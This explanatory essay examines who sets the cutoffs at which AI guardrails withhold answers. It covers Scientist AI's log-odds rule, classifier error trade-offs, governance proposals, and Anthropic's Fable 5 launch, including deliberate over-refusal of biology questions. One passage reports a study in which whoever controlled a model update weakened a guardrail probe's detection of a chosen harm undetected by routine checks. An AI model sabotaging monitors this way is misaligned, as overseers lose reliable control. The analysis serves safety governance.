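# Who sets the thresholds at which AI systems withhold answers, and whether the cutoffs should be public

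## What a withholding threshold is and which choices make it strict or lax

An AI model that can explain how vaccines work may also be able to help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and one that finds flaws in software can help to repair the software or break into it. Developers of public chatbots therefore put a guardrail between the model and the user to check each request or answer before anything goes out. Many guardrails produce a numerical estimate of harm and hold the answer back if the estimate reaches a fixed cutoff, called the withholding threshold. The estimate often comes from a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked.

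A low cutoff makes a system strict, so it refuses many harmless questions along with the dangerous ones, while a high cutoff makes it lax. The choice affects people who have never heard of it, such as a toxicologist who cannot get an answer about a poison. Whoever sets the cutoff has less power than one might expect, because the number only partly determines which answers are withheld.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

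The most explicit withholding threshold comes from Scientist AI, a design from research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, and suggested using it to check the outputs of other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then specified the check exactly.

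The system uses a predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. Before the system releases an answer, the code around the predictor asks it for two more probabilities: that of a particular harmful event if the answer is released, and that of the same event if the system abstains. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least alpha, the cutoff set for a single answer, the system outputs a "no prediction" symbol instead.

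The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or one to four. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With p₀ for the probability of harm after abstaining and p₁ for the probability after answering, the guardrail computes

rise = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the odds, so alpha limits the factor by which an answer may multiply the odds of harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 in a million if the system abstains and 3 in a million if it answers. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when they are this small, so answering triples the odds and raises their logarithm by ln 3, about 1.10. If alpha is 0.69 (ln 2, a doubling of the odds), the guardrail withholds the answer. If alpha is 1.61 (ln 5, a fivefold increase),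 it releases the answer.

This measure is relative, so it can give the same score to very different increases in risk. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 10 percent to 25 percent also triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. It gets the same score of 1.10 and passes the same cutoff of 1.61, although it adds fifteen percentage points of risk where the first answer added two in a million. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner of this design that sets a cutoff on the absolute probability of harm. An absolute cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would stop the second answer and pass the first. It would also stop every answer, however harmless, wherever the background risk was already above 1 in 1,000. The relative measure avoids this by counting only what an answer adds.

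The minimum value, or floor, set for probabilities can also change whether an answer is withheld. Log-odds approach minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so the 2026 design replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. The worked example needs a floor below 1 in a million. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, both of its probabilities would become 1 in 100,000, the calculated rise would be zero, and the answer would pass any cutoff above zero.

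Alpha applies to each answer separately. Bengio and colleagues also define a system-level limit, A_safe, which caps the difference in the log-odds of harm between a world in which the guarded system answers its queries under the alpha rule and one in which it abstains on all of them. A predictor that exceeds the cap counts as "dangerous", and the paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor. A system can respect alpha on every answer and still exceed A_safe, since small permitted rises can add up.

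The 2026 paper treats A_safe as a value set outside the mathematics. It says that the designer fixes this limit and that the choice is normative, but it does not argue that the designer is the right person to make it. According to the paper, a lower A_safe permits less residual risk but also makes more predictors count as dangerous, which may weaken the theorem's assurance. The paper recommends a conservative choice of alpha to allow for estimation error. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail decides according to "our risk tolerances", but the proposal does not specify whose tolerances these are.

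The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse by humans, the case that worries most developers of public chatbots. It covers a predictor that has acquired hidden aims of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the plain-language summary from Bengio's nonprofit, states the same limit. A developer could still define the harmful event as a poisoning or a cyberattack and apply the alpha rule to it. The rule would work mechanically, but the theorem would give no assurance about people who set out to misuse honest answers.

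### False refusals and missed harms

A guardrail that blocks requests scoring above a cutoff can block a harmless request, called a false refusal, or let a harmful one through, called a missed harm. In practice, no cutoff avoids both errors, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner, for example, may type nearly the same sentence. Within that overlap, lowering the cutoff catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

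*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) shows how sharply missed harmful instructions and false alarms can trade off. The study tested guards that screen instructions to AI-controlled robots, using 71 harmless instructions to set the cutoffs. With cutoffs that flagged one or two of the 71, between 50 and 90 percent of the runs with subtler harmful instructions got through, depending on the guard. Stricter cutoffs, which flagged seven of the 71, reduced that to between 13 and 62 percent but caused more false alarms, including up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions. These figures are rough because each of the laxer cutoffs rests on one or two high-scoring examples. For another group of harmful instructions, whose scores barely overlapped with the harmless ones, resetting the cutoff removed most of the misses. A better estimator can catch the same share of harmful instructions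 with fewer false alarms, which changing the cutoff alone can't do.

Percentages also hide how many people a threshold affects. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that a guardrail blocks half of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 50 harmful ones, lets another 50 through, and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 50 blocked requests would have caused, which the classifier's scores don't show. It is a poor tradeoff if the requests were for rude jokes, but perhaps an excellent one if they were about nerve agents.

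Some threshold-setters deliberately accept more false refusals. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) derives two cutoffs for each classifier it tests, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed. The other, which the paper calls pessimistic, is the lowest score that any known harmful text received. It catches every harmful text in the collection but also blocks every harmless text that scores at or above that level. The band between the two cutoffs works as a safety margin, which Anthropic also built into its model Claude Fable 5. The margin's reliability depends on the collection, because a harmful text unlike any in it may still score below the pessimistic cutoff, and one mislabelled text can lower that cutoff considerably.

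All of this assumes that a guard's scores vary smoothly, but some guards' scores do not. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons in words before giving its verdict and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were at zero or one, so moving the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 would change almost nothing. When held to a 1 percent rate of false refusals, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

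### The choices that fix strictness

The cutoff is one of at least six choices that together decide whether a user gets an answer. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time, using the earlier example of an answer that triples the odds of harm. The figures are illustrative, and the cutoff is 0.69 unless a row lists a different one.

| Choice | The guardrail withholds the answer | The user gets an answer |
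|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Any death by poisoning: the odds triple, a rise of 1.10 | Only an event with 1,000 deaths or more: the odds grow by half, a rise of 0.41 |
| Estimator | Puts harm after answering at 3 in a million | Puts harm after the same answer at 1.5 in a million, a rise of 0.41 |
| Cutoff | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Safety margin | Cutoff of 1.61, less a margin of 0.70 | Cutoff of 1.61, no margin |
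| Who is exempt | A member of the public, at 0.69 | A vetted researcher with trusted access, at 1.61 |
| What follows a block | A plain refusal | A fallback: a less capable model answers instead |

In the first two rows, the outcome reverses even though the cutoff stays the same. Whoever controls the definition of harm or the estimator can therefore make a system stricter or laxer while truthfully reporting that the threshold has not changed.

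A threshold's strictness depends partly on how the harmful event is defined. Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to the designer and call it a difficult normative question that they do not resolve. One of their examples is severe mental-health harm to N users of a chatbot. Whoever chooses N determines much of the threshold's strictness, because an answer that noticeably raises the probability of harm to one person may barely change the probability of harm to ten thousand. Strictness also depends on how vague safety rules are interpreted. In the 2025 version, the guardrail considers several readings of a rule and may block an output if it leads to harm under any reasonable reading, so whoever decides which readings are reasonable has considerable influence over what gets through.

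The estimator matters at least as much, as the 2024 forerunner showed with a toy game. A simulated player chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and the game "exploded" if any single reward exceeded a certain level. The guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above the cutoff. In one version, the estimate came from the most pessimistic theory among those still plausible, and a separate setting determined how implausible a theory could be and still be considered. (The 2024 paper also calls this setting alpha, but it is unrelated to the later cutoff.) Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each guardrail. When only the most plausible theories were considered, the guardrail rejected few actions and the game often exploded. With many theories included, it rejected almost everything, which led to few explosions but little reward, even at the higher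 cutoffs.

A guardrail's strictness can change without anyone intending it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrails that read the internal activity of a language model. They set each cutoff to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the guardrail or the cutoff. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, in the worst case from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In one, it fell to half or less, so the guardrail had become laxer than its operator believed. A standard quality measure, which records whether harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, hardly moved in any of the 18, so an operator who relied on it would have missed the change. Resetting the cutoff on stored harmless prompts brought the rate of false alarms back to its target, which means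 the operator had to change the number to keep the strictness the same. Shire and Kim also tested sabotage. In some trials, someone who controlled the update could weaken detection of one chosen kind of harm without two routine checks detecting it, though a further check on labelled harmful prompts did reveal it.

One company may also build the estimator while another sets the cutoff. OpenAI offers outside developers a free moderation model, and they decide whether to filter content, send it to a reviewer, or act against the account based on its results. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns yes-or-no verdicts and a separate score for each category of harm, so developers can ignore the verdicts and apply their own cutoffs to the scores. Those cutoffs are meaningful only for the model that produced the scores. In *Omni-moderation-latest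 is way too sensitive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer adharbertwork reported that switching to the newer model raised the number of flagged items from about 10 a day to about 1,000, and that raising the cutoffs had not solved the problem. This is a single complaint, but it is consistent with what Shire and Kim measured.

A system usually also has a rule for turning scores into a decision. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that rescores an answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes. It stops the answer if the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.975 after any one token, or 0.70 after two tokens in a row. Two consecutive scores of 0.75 would therefore stop an answer that an isolated score of 0.95 would not. Someone who knew only the 0.975 cutoff would think the guard far more permissive than it is.

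The harm done by a false refusal depends on what the system does after it blocks an answer. *SAGE* (2026) lists five possible responses to a harm estimate: a normal answer, a limited safe one, a refusal that points the user elsewhere, an internal review, and the start of a pre-authorised incident process. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a guardrail might hand over to a simpler AI or defer to humans. If a mild response is available, whoever sets the threshold can choose a lower cutoff, since a wrongly blocked user still gets something. Exemptions have a similar effect. If vetted toxicologists have their own, looser cutoff, a strict public one does less damage to toxicology, though it still applies to unvetted students.

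The alpha rule uses abstention as its baseline, on the assumption that saying nothing is the cautious choice. According to the paper that proposes the rule, this assumption can fail, and such cases need a separate analysis. One such case is a person who has just swallowed the wrong pills and asks about the dose.

### Why no guardrail can promise to get everything right

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves exactly when better engineering could eliminate both kinds of error. In the proof, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and it is decidable if some algorithm can tell, for every possible text and in finite time, whether the text belongs to the set. For a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard, one that stops everything forbidden and nothing else, is possible if the policy is decidable and impossible if it is not.

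A perfect guard exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids a given text. If there is such an algorithm, it is itself the perfect guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, one can decide whether a text is forbidden by searching the model's possible prompts for one that yields the text, then running the guard on that prompt. If the policy is undecidable, meaning no such algorithm exists, every guard must make infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could fix a finite number with a list of exceptions and so create a perfect guard. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted texts.

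A computer can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program would do something harmful when run. The program might do harm only if some calculation ends, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will end.

How much the theorem matters for a working chatbot is debatable. Any system with a maximum answer length has finitely many outputs, so a perfect guard for it exists in principle, although no general method produces one. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any given pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted answer, but a low average error gives little protection against an attacker, who does not choose requests at random. Measurements like those on the robot guards are more informative about a particular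 product. The proof does rule out a kind of promise that companies may like to make and regulators to demand, namely that a system which can produce any text will never output material defined by its meaning or effects and will still answer everything else.

Amer and colleagues conclude that whoever sets a withholding policy has to choose how to divide its errors between wrongly refusing and wrongly answering, and should do so openly. They warn against treating refusals as harmless, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning or a remedy. They recommend a rule rather than an absolute ban. The rule would specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what use and against what kind of adversary, and who reviews the cases that the guard gets wrong.

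## Who has the right to decide: tests of legitimacy and accountability

Setting any withholding threshold requires judging how likely an answer is to cause harm and how much risk is acceptable. A toxicologist or a machine-learning engineer can use evidence to estimate the likelihood better than most people can, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much risk to accept, because that depends on values.

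### Evidence and values

A simple rule shows where each judgement comes in. Suppose a guardrail estimates the probability p that a request is harmful. Let H stand for how bad it is to answer a harmful request, and B for how bad it is to refuse a harmless one. On average, answering costs p × H and refusing costs (1 − p) × B, so refusing is better whenever

p > B / (B + H)

Evidence can improve estimates of p and help with H, for instance by showing how many people a poison could kill. But no experiment will show how many false refusals of students are as bad as one poisoning. Two people who agree on all the chemistry may therefore set different cutoffs. Someone who considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a false refusal gets a cutoff of 1 in 100, while someone who considers it 999 times as bad gets 1 in 1,000.

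Regulators disagree in the same way even in industries with decades of accident data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the limits that different authorities set on deadly accidents. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the maximum acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million a year, set by a UK safety authority for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion a year, set by a Swiss authority for fixed installations and tunnels. The hazards differ, but these are limits on risk rather than estimates of it, so better measurement alone would not close the gap.

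The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit contains a further value judgement. It caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people at 10⁻⁵/N². An accident that kills 1,000 people instead of 10 is a hundred times as deadly but must be 10,000 times less likely. Someone decided that one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total death toll, and engineers could not have derived that judgement from reactor data.

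The line between evidence and values is somewhat blurred. An engineer who does not know which of several theories of harm is right has to decide how pessimistic to be, as in the toy game where considering more theories made the guardrail block almost everything. Koessler and colleagues class caution under uncertainty as a value judgement, along with the worth of a human life and of future generations. Experts understand the theories, but knowing how to calculate a risk does not entitle them to decide how much of it other people should run. It makes more sense to have them write down the choices built into an estimator, so that someone with authority can accept or change them.

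### Who gains from an answer and who bears the risk

A developer's argument that it owns the system and can decide what to sell works well enough for risks that fall on a consenting customer. An adult who asks how to fast for ten days bears the risk personally, so the customer and the company could reasonably settle between them how frank the answer should be. The argument is weaker when someone asks for help with a nerve agent, because that person's neighbours have not agreed to the risk and most of them will never hear about the question.

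Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose a borderline answer earns the developer 1 cent, is worth 10 cents to the user, and has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1, about nine times the combined gain. If the developer expects lawsuits and lost reputation to cost it only 0.5 percent of any damage, its own expected cost is half a cent, so answering is profitable. A company that counts only its own costs and revenue will therefore set the cutoff too high, even if it has no bad motives or false beliefs.

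The same mismatch can also make a developer too strict. If a false refusal delays a vaccine, the company loses a few cents, while patients lose far more. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators use company revenue to estimate an activity's benefits, and warn that this method could miss fundamental scientific advances if applied to AI. A developer that fears one scandal more than a thousand frustrated chemists may refuse too much. Because of these externalities, a developer's interests are a poor guide to the right cutoff, and whether they make it too strict or too lenient depends on the case.

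### The case for regulators

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, particularly where companies' activities impose risks on the rest of society. These thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a company may accept when it develops or releases a model. For example, a threshold might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

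Such a limit is closer to the system-level limit in the Scientist AI design than to the cutoff for a single answer. The argument still applies to single-answer cutoffs, because they are one means of keeping the total risk within the limit. Aviation already divides the work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

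Koessler and colleagues want regulators and companies to measure any increase in risk in absolute terms, whereas the alpha rule uses a relative measure. Anyone with the authority to approve a value for alpha should therefore also have a say in whether the guardrail uses an absolute or a relative measure.

They do not recommend that regulators simply pick a number and enforce it, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents, and the worst events are rare. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points, so neither has all the relevant information.

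Koessler and colleagues also warn that although fixing a risk threshold in advance stops a company from looking at an estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable, it gives the company a stronger reason to make the estimate come out low. Regulators could check the company's estimates, require outside assessors, or split one estimate into several. For a biological attack, different assessors would each estimate how much AI adds to the risk at one stage, which makes it harder for any of them to skew the total.

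Guardrails are especially vulnerable to this problem, since a developer held to a strict cutoff could switch to an estimator that gives lower scores. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. They advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards.

### The case for those who know the system

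Unreliable estimates are also a reason to leave the choice to developers. A developer can examine the requests its guardrail blocked, measure how many were harmless, and correct a bad cutoff quickly. Koessler and colleagues concede that a regulator would need a lot of effort and expertise just to verify that a company complied with a risk threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its issue brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have data on well-understood failures, and that AI has no comparable record. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise, since developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk.

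The Frontier Model Forum defines a capability threshold as the point at which a model without safeguards may pose unacceptable risk to society, so someone has to make a value judgement about what is unacceptable. If a company never states how much risk it tolerates, its choice of safeguards implies an answer that outsiders will find hard to examine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. The policies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only the published policies, so some companies may be more exact in practice.

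The Forum calls for a multilateral discussion of the value trade-offs with stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle, rather than claiming the decision for its members. Elsewhere in the brief, it gives developers, deployers and regulators as examples of the actors involved. People who never use AI but could suffer from its misuse are not obviously included. A discussion also needs a rule for what happens when participants disagree, and the brief does not propose one.

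### What experts favour

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD's AI policy group and the University of Oxford. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's network, and 166 took part. Among those who gave their sector, academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and about a quarter. Almost half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

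The survey had 98 optional statements about designing, setting and enforcing thresholds. Participants rated them from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 127 people rated each of the statements about who should decide.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, AI companies, academia, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
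| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Control by companies alone received the lowest score of all 98 statements. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set received the second-highest, 1.54. So the experts ranked governments above companies, as Koessler and colleagues do, but they did not want governments to act alone either.

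The experts' support for panels is less informative than it looks, because a body that includes everyone is easy to endorse and the survey did not establish who should prevail when its members disagree. Many of these experts might accept a regulator that had to consult such a panel but kept the final say, although none of the survey's statements described that arrangement. Schuett and colleagues also caution that the survey had no question on whether thresholds are appropriate at all, which may have implied that they are.

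The experts were less keen on hearing from the public. Asked whose input threshold-setters should seek, they rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43) and the public lowest (0.66), below AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Some participants worried that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a fair reason not to ask the public how likely a harm is, but a much weaker reason not to ask how much risk they will accept, since their own lives are at stake. The researchers also ran an online consultation open to anyone, but only 45 people took part.

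Participants in a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris reached similar conclusions. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries, civil society and the EU AI Office. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants acknowledged that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which involves value judgements that a precise-looking probability can conceal. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public to take part continuously.

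The participants were less united on whether to copy aviation and nuclear power. Some stressed that AI systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The participants did not agree on who should make the final decision, and the organisers still list how to govern thresholds effectively as an open question.

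### What the public will accept

Surveys suggest that the public prefers strict limits and has little trust in companies to set them. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety, and 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

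The respondents' answers are hard to turn into a cutoff. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight. A chatbot that met that standard for each answer and gave a billion answers a week would cause about 33 deaths a week. The respondents presumably had something safer in mind, but whoever sets the threshold would have to guess how much safer.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These results support giving public authorities a role, but they do not settle how strict a chatbot should be.

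OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to asking about refusals. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

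The exercise probably reveals little about how people would treat a request about a nerve agent. OpenAI built the prompts around principles that people could plausibly see as subjective, such as fairness and presenting a range of opinions. Participants also judged each case in isolation, without weighing how a permissive answer might harm someone else.

OpenAI kept the final decision. After an internal review, it adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, deferred others, and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It said it was less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy. It did not check its final proposals with the participants. The company acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not confer enough legitimacy. Ziosi and colleagues report harsher criticism from other researchers, who use the term "pluralism washing" for attempts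 to build diverse values into AI without changing the underlying imbalance of power.

None of these exercises presented people with the trade-off in setting a cutoff. A future one could use the earlier example of a guardrail that stops 50 harmful requests but also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. A panel of ordinary people could hear from toxicologists, security officials and users whose harmless questions the system refused, then decide whether to move the cutoff.

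### Five tests for a threshold-setter

Anyone who proposes to set a withholding threshold for other people, whether a company, a regulator or an independent board, should face the following tests.

1. Authority from those affected. The people who could suffer from a missed harm or a false refusal should have some way to choose, instruct or remove the threshold-setter. A user's acceptance of the terms of service does not bind the neighbours. A national regulator has a better claim, through elected government, but only over its own country, and a misused answer can do harm anywhere.

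2. Competence and access to evidence. A threshold-setter needs to see the definition of harm, the estimator, the error rates and the exemptions as well as the cutoff. It also needs information about attackers, which may be in government hands. If it cannot check the developer's harm estimates, it may approve a strict number that has little effect.

3. Independence from the revenue at stake. Nobody whose pay, budget or share price rises when the system answers more questions should have the final say. The opposite bias matters too, since an official whom the public blames for every disaster but never for a delayed vaccine has a reason to refuse too much.

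4. A duty to give reasons and hear appeals. The reasons should include roughly how many false refusals the threshold-setter will accept to prevent one missed harm, because that is the value judgement that outsiders need to examine. A toxicologist whom the system wrongly refuses can appeal. Future victims of a missed harm cannot, so someone must be able to object on their behalf before a cutoff becomes looser.

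5. Consequences for getting it wrong. These might be dismissal, a fine, legal liability or the reversal of the decision, and they should apply to excessive refusals as well as to missed harms. Catastrophes are too rare to serve as the only trigger. A threshold-setter could be reckless for years and stay lucky, so the penalties should also cover ignored warnings, concealed error rates and unexplained changes to the cutoff.

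## When the developer sets the threshold

The company that builds a model usually decides what the model will not answer. Anthropic has described how it makes these decisions in more detail than most developers. Its launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 involved nearly every choice a developer can make about when a model should refuse.

### Building a refusal classifier

Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), begins with a set of written rules called a constitution. The constitution lists the kinds of content that a classifier should block and the kinds it should let through. The paper's example for chemical weapons restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals, and permits explanations of household products and high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted content, the classifier refuses too many harmless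 questions.

To get many examples on each side of the line, the researchers had a model without refusal training write requests and answers for every category, then translated and rephrased these to add variety. They also added simulated attempts to get around the safeguards and ordinary harmless requests. They trained two language models as classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request. The other estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if that score passes a threshold.

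Anthropic's researchers chose that threshold by first deciding how many refusals they would tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that they ran the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chose the cutoff at which it refused 0.1 percent of them. With 100,000 conversations, the cutoff would be the 100th highest score. The value judgement is in choosing 0.1 percent rather than 0.01 or 1, and the resulting cutoff is not a probability of harm that anyone has judged acceptable. This method also doesn't account for how bad a missed harm is compared with a false refusal, so a classifier for rude jokes and one for nerve agents could both be set to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations.

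The need to limit computing also shapes the design. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, and they raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing by having a classifier that uses little of it screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In one version, about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage. To avoid missing harmful requests, the researchers set the first cutoff so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They set the second to limit false refusals and meet the 0.1 percent budget. A harmful request gets an answer if it scores below either cutoff. Their final system flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic.

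Developers of guard models commonly use a cutoff of 0.5, but it does not suit every classifier. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, found that two guards did best at about 0.1 on F1, a measure that rewards both catching harmful content and avoiding false alarms. For a different filter, *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that F1 peaked at 0.60. It also warned that the cutoff with the best F1 may not be the one that lets through the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of false refusals. On one well-known collection of harmful prompts, moving the cutoff over a wide range made almost no difference, because the filter gave nearly all of the prompts very high scores. A developer who tested only on that collection might conclude that the cutoff is unimportant.

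### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At launch, Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Software companies using the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) had to set up this fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every call to the model must include the fallback setting, so if a company forgot it in one part of its product, users there would get refusals for flagged requests.

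The cybersecurity classifiers use the two-stage design. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the company weighted the training examples towards long tasks that the model carries out alone, because these are what make widespread abuse possible. On one benchmark of building software exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

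Anthropic later published the rules behind these classifiers, which sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attempts to break into a client's network | Block, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
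| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, with some false refusals |

One of these rules depends on what competitors offer. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only the software flaws that other widely available models can also find. There is a good argument for this, since withholding what attackers can get elsewhere achieves little and deprives defenders of help. But the boundary then loosens whenever a rival releases a model that can find more flaws, even if those flaws are just as damaging. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to one another could weaken their standards together.

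Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the safety margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

The biology block was the broadest. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because newer models could help with laboratory science and well-resourced groups might exploit them. Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most people affected would be legitimate users.

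Anthropic's reason was that a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and it wanted people to have the model's other abilities sooner. According to the system card, the company prioritized robustness and coverage in its classifiers generally so that it could launch more quickly, and planned to improve precision afterwards. In effect, Anthropic chose the cutoff and the release date together. A stricter cutoff made an earlier release defensible but left biologists with a weaker model.

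Anthropic largely used its own discretion, rather than its written capability thresholds, to decide how strict Fable 5 should be. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also placed the model in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers. It added the broader blocks anyway, which seems prudent given its doubts, but a company can use the same discretion to relax a safeguard that its policy never required.

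Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions, but an average like this can hide a complete loss of service for a minority. If 4 percent of sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the figure would still be accurate, and no biologist could use Fable 5 for work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic also reported that, through the API, Fable 5 refused just 0.01 percent of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The classifiers and model switching were active during that test, so a prompt that Opus answered presumably did not count as a refusal.

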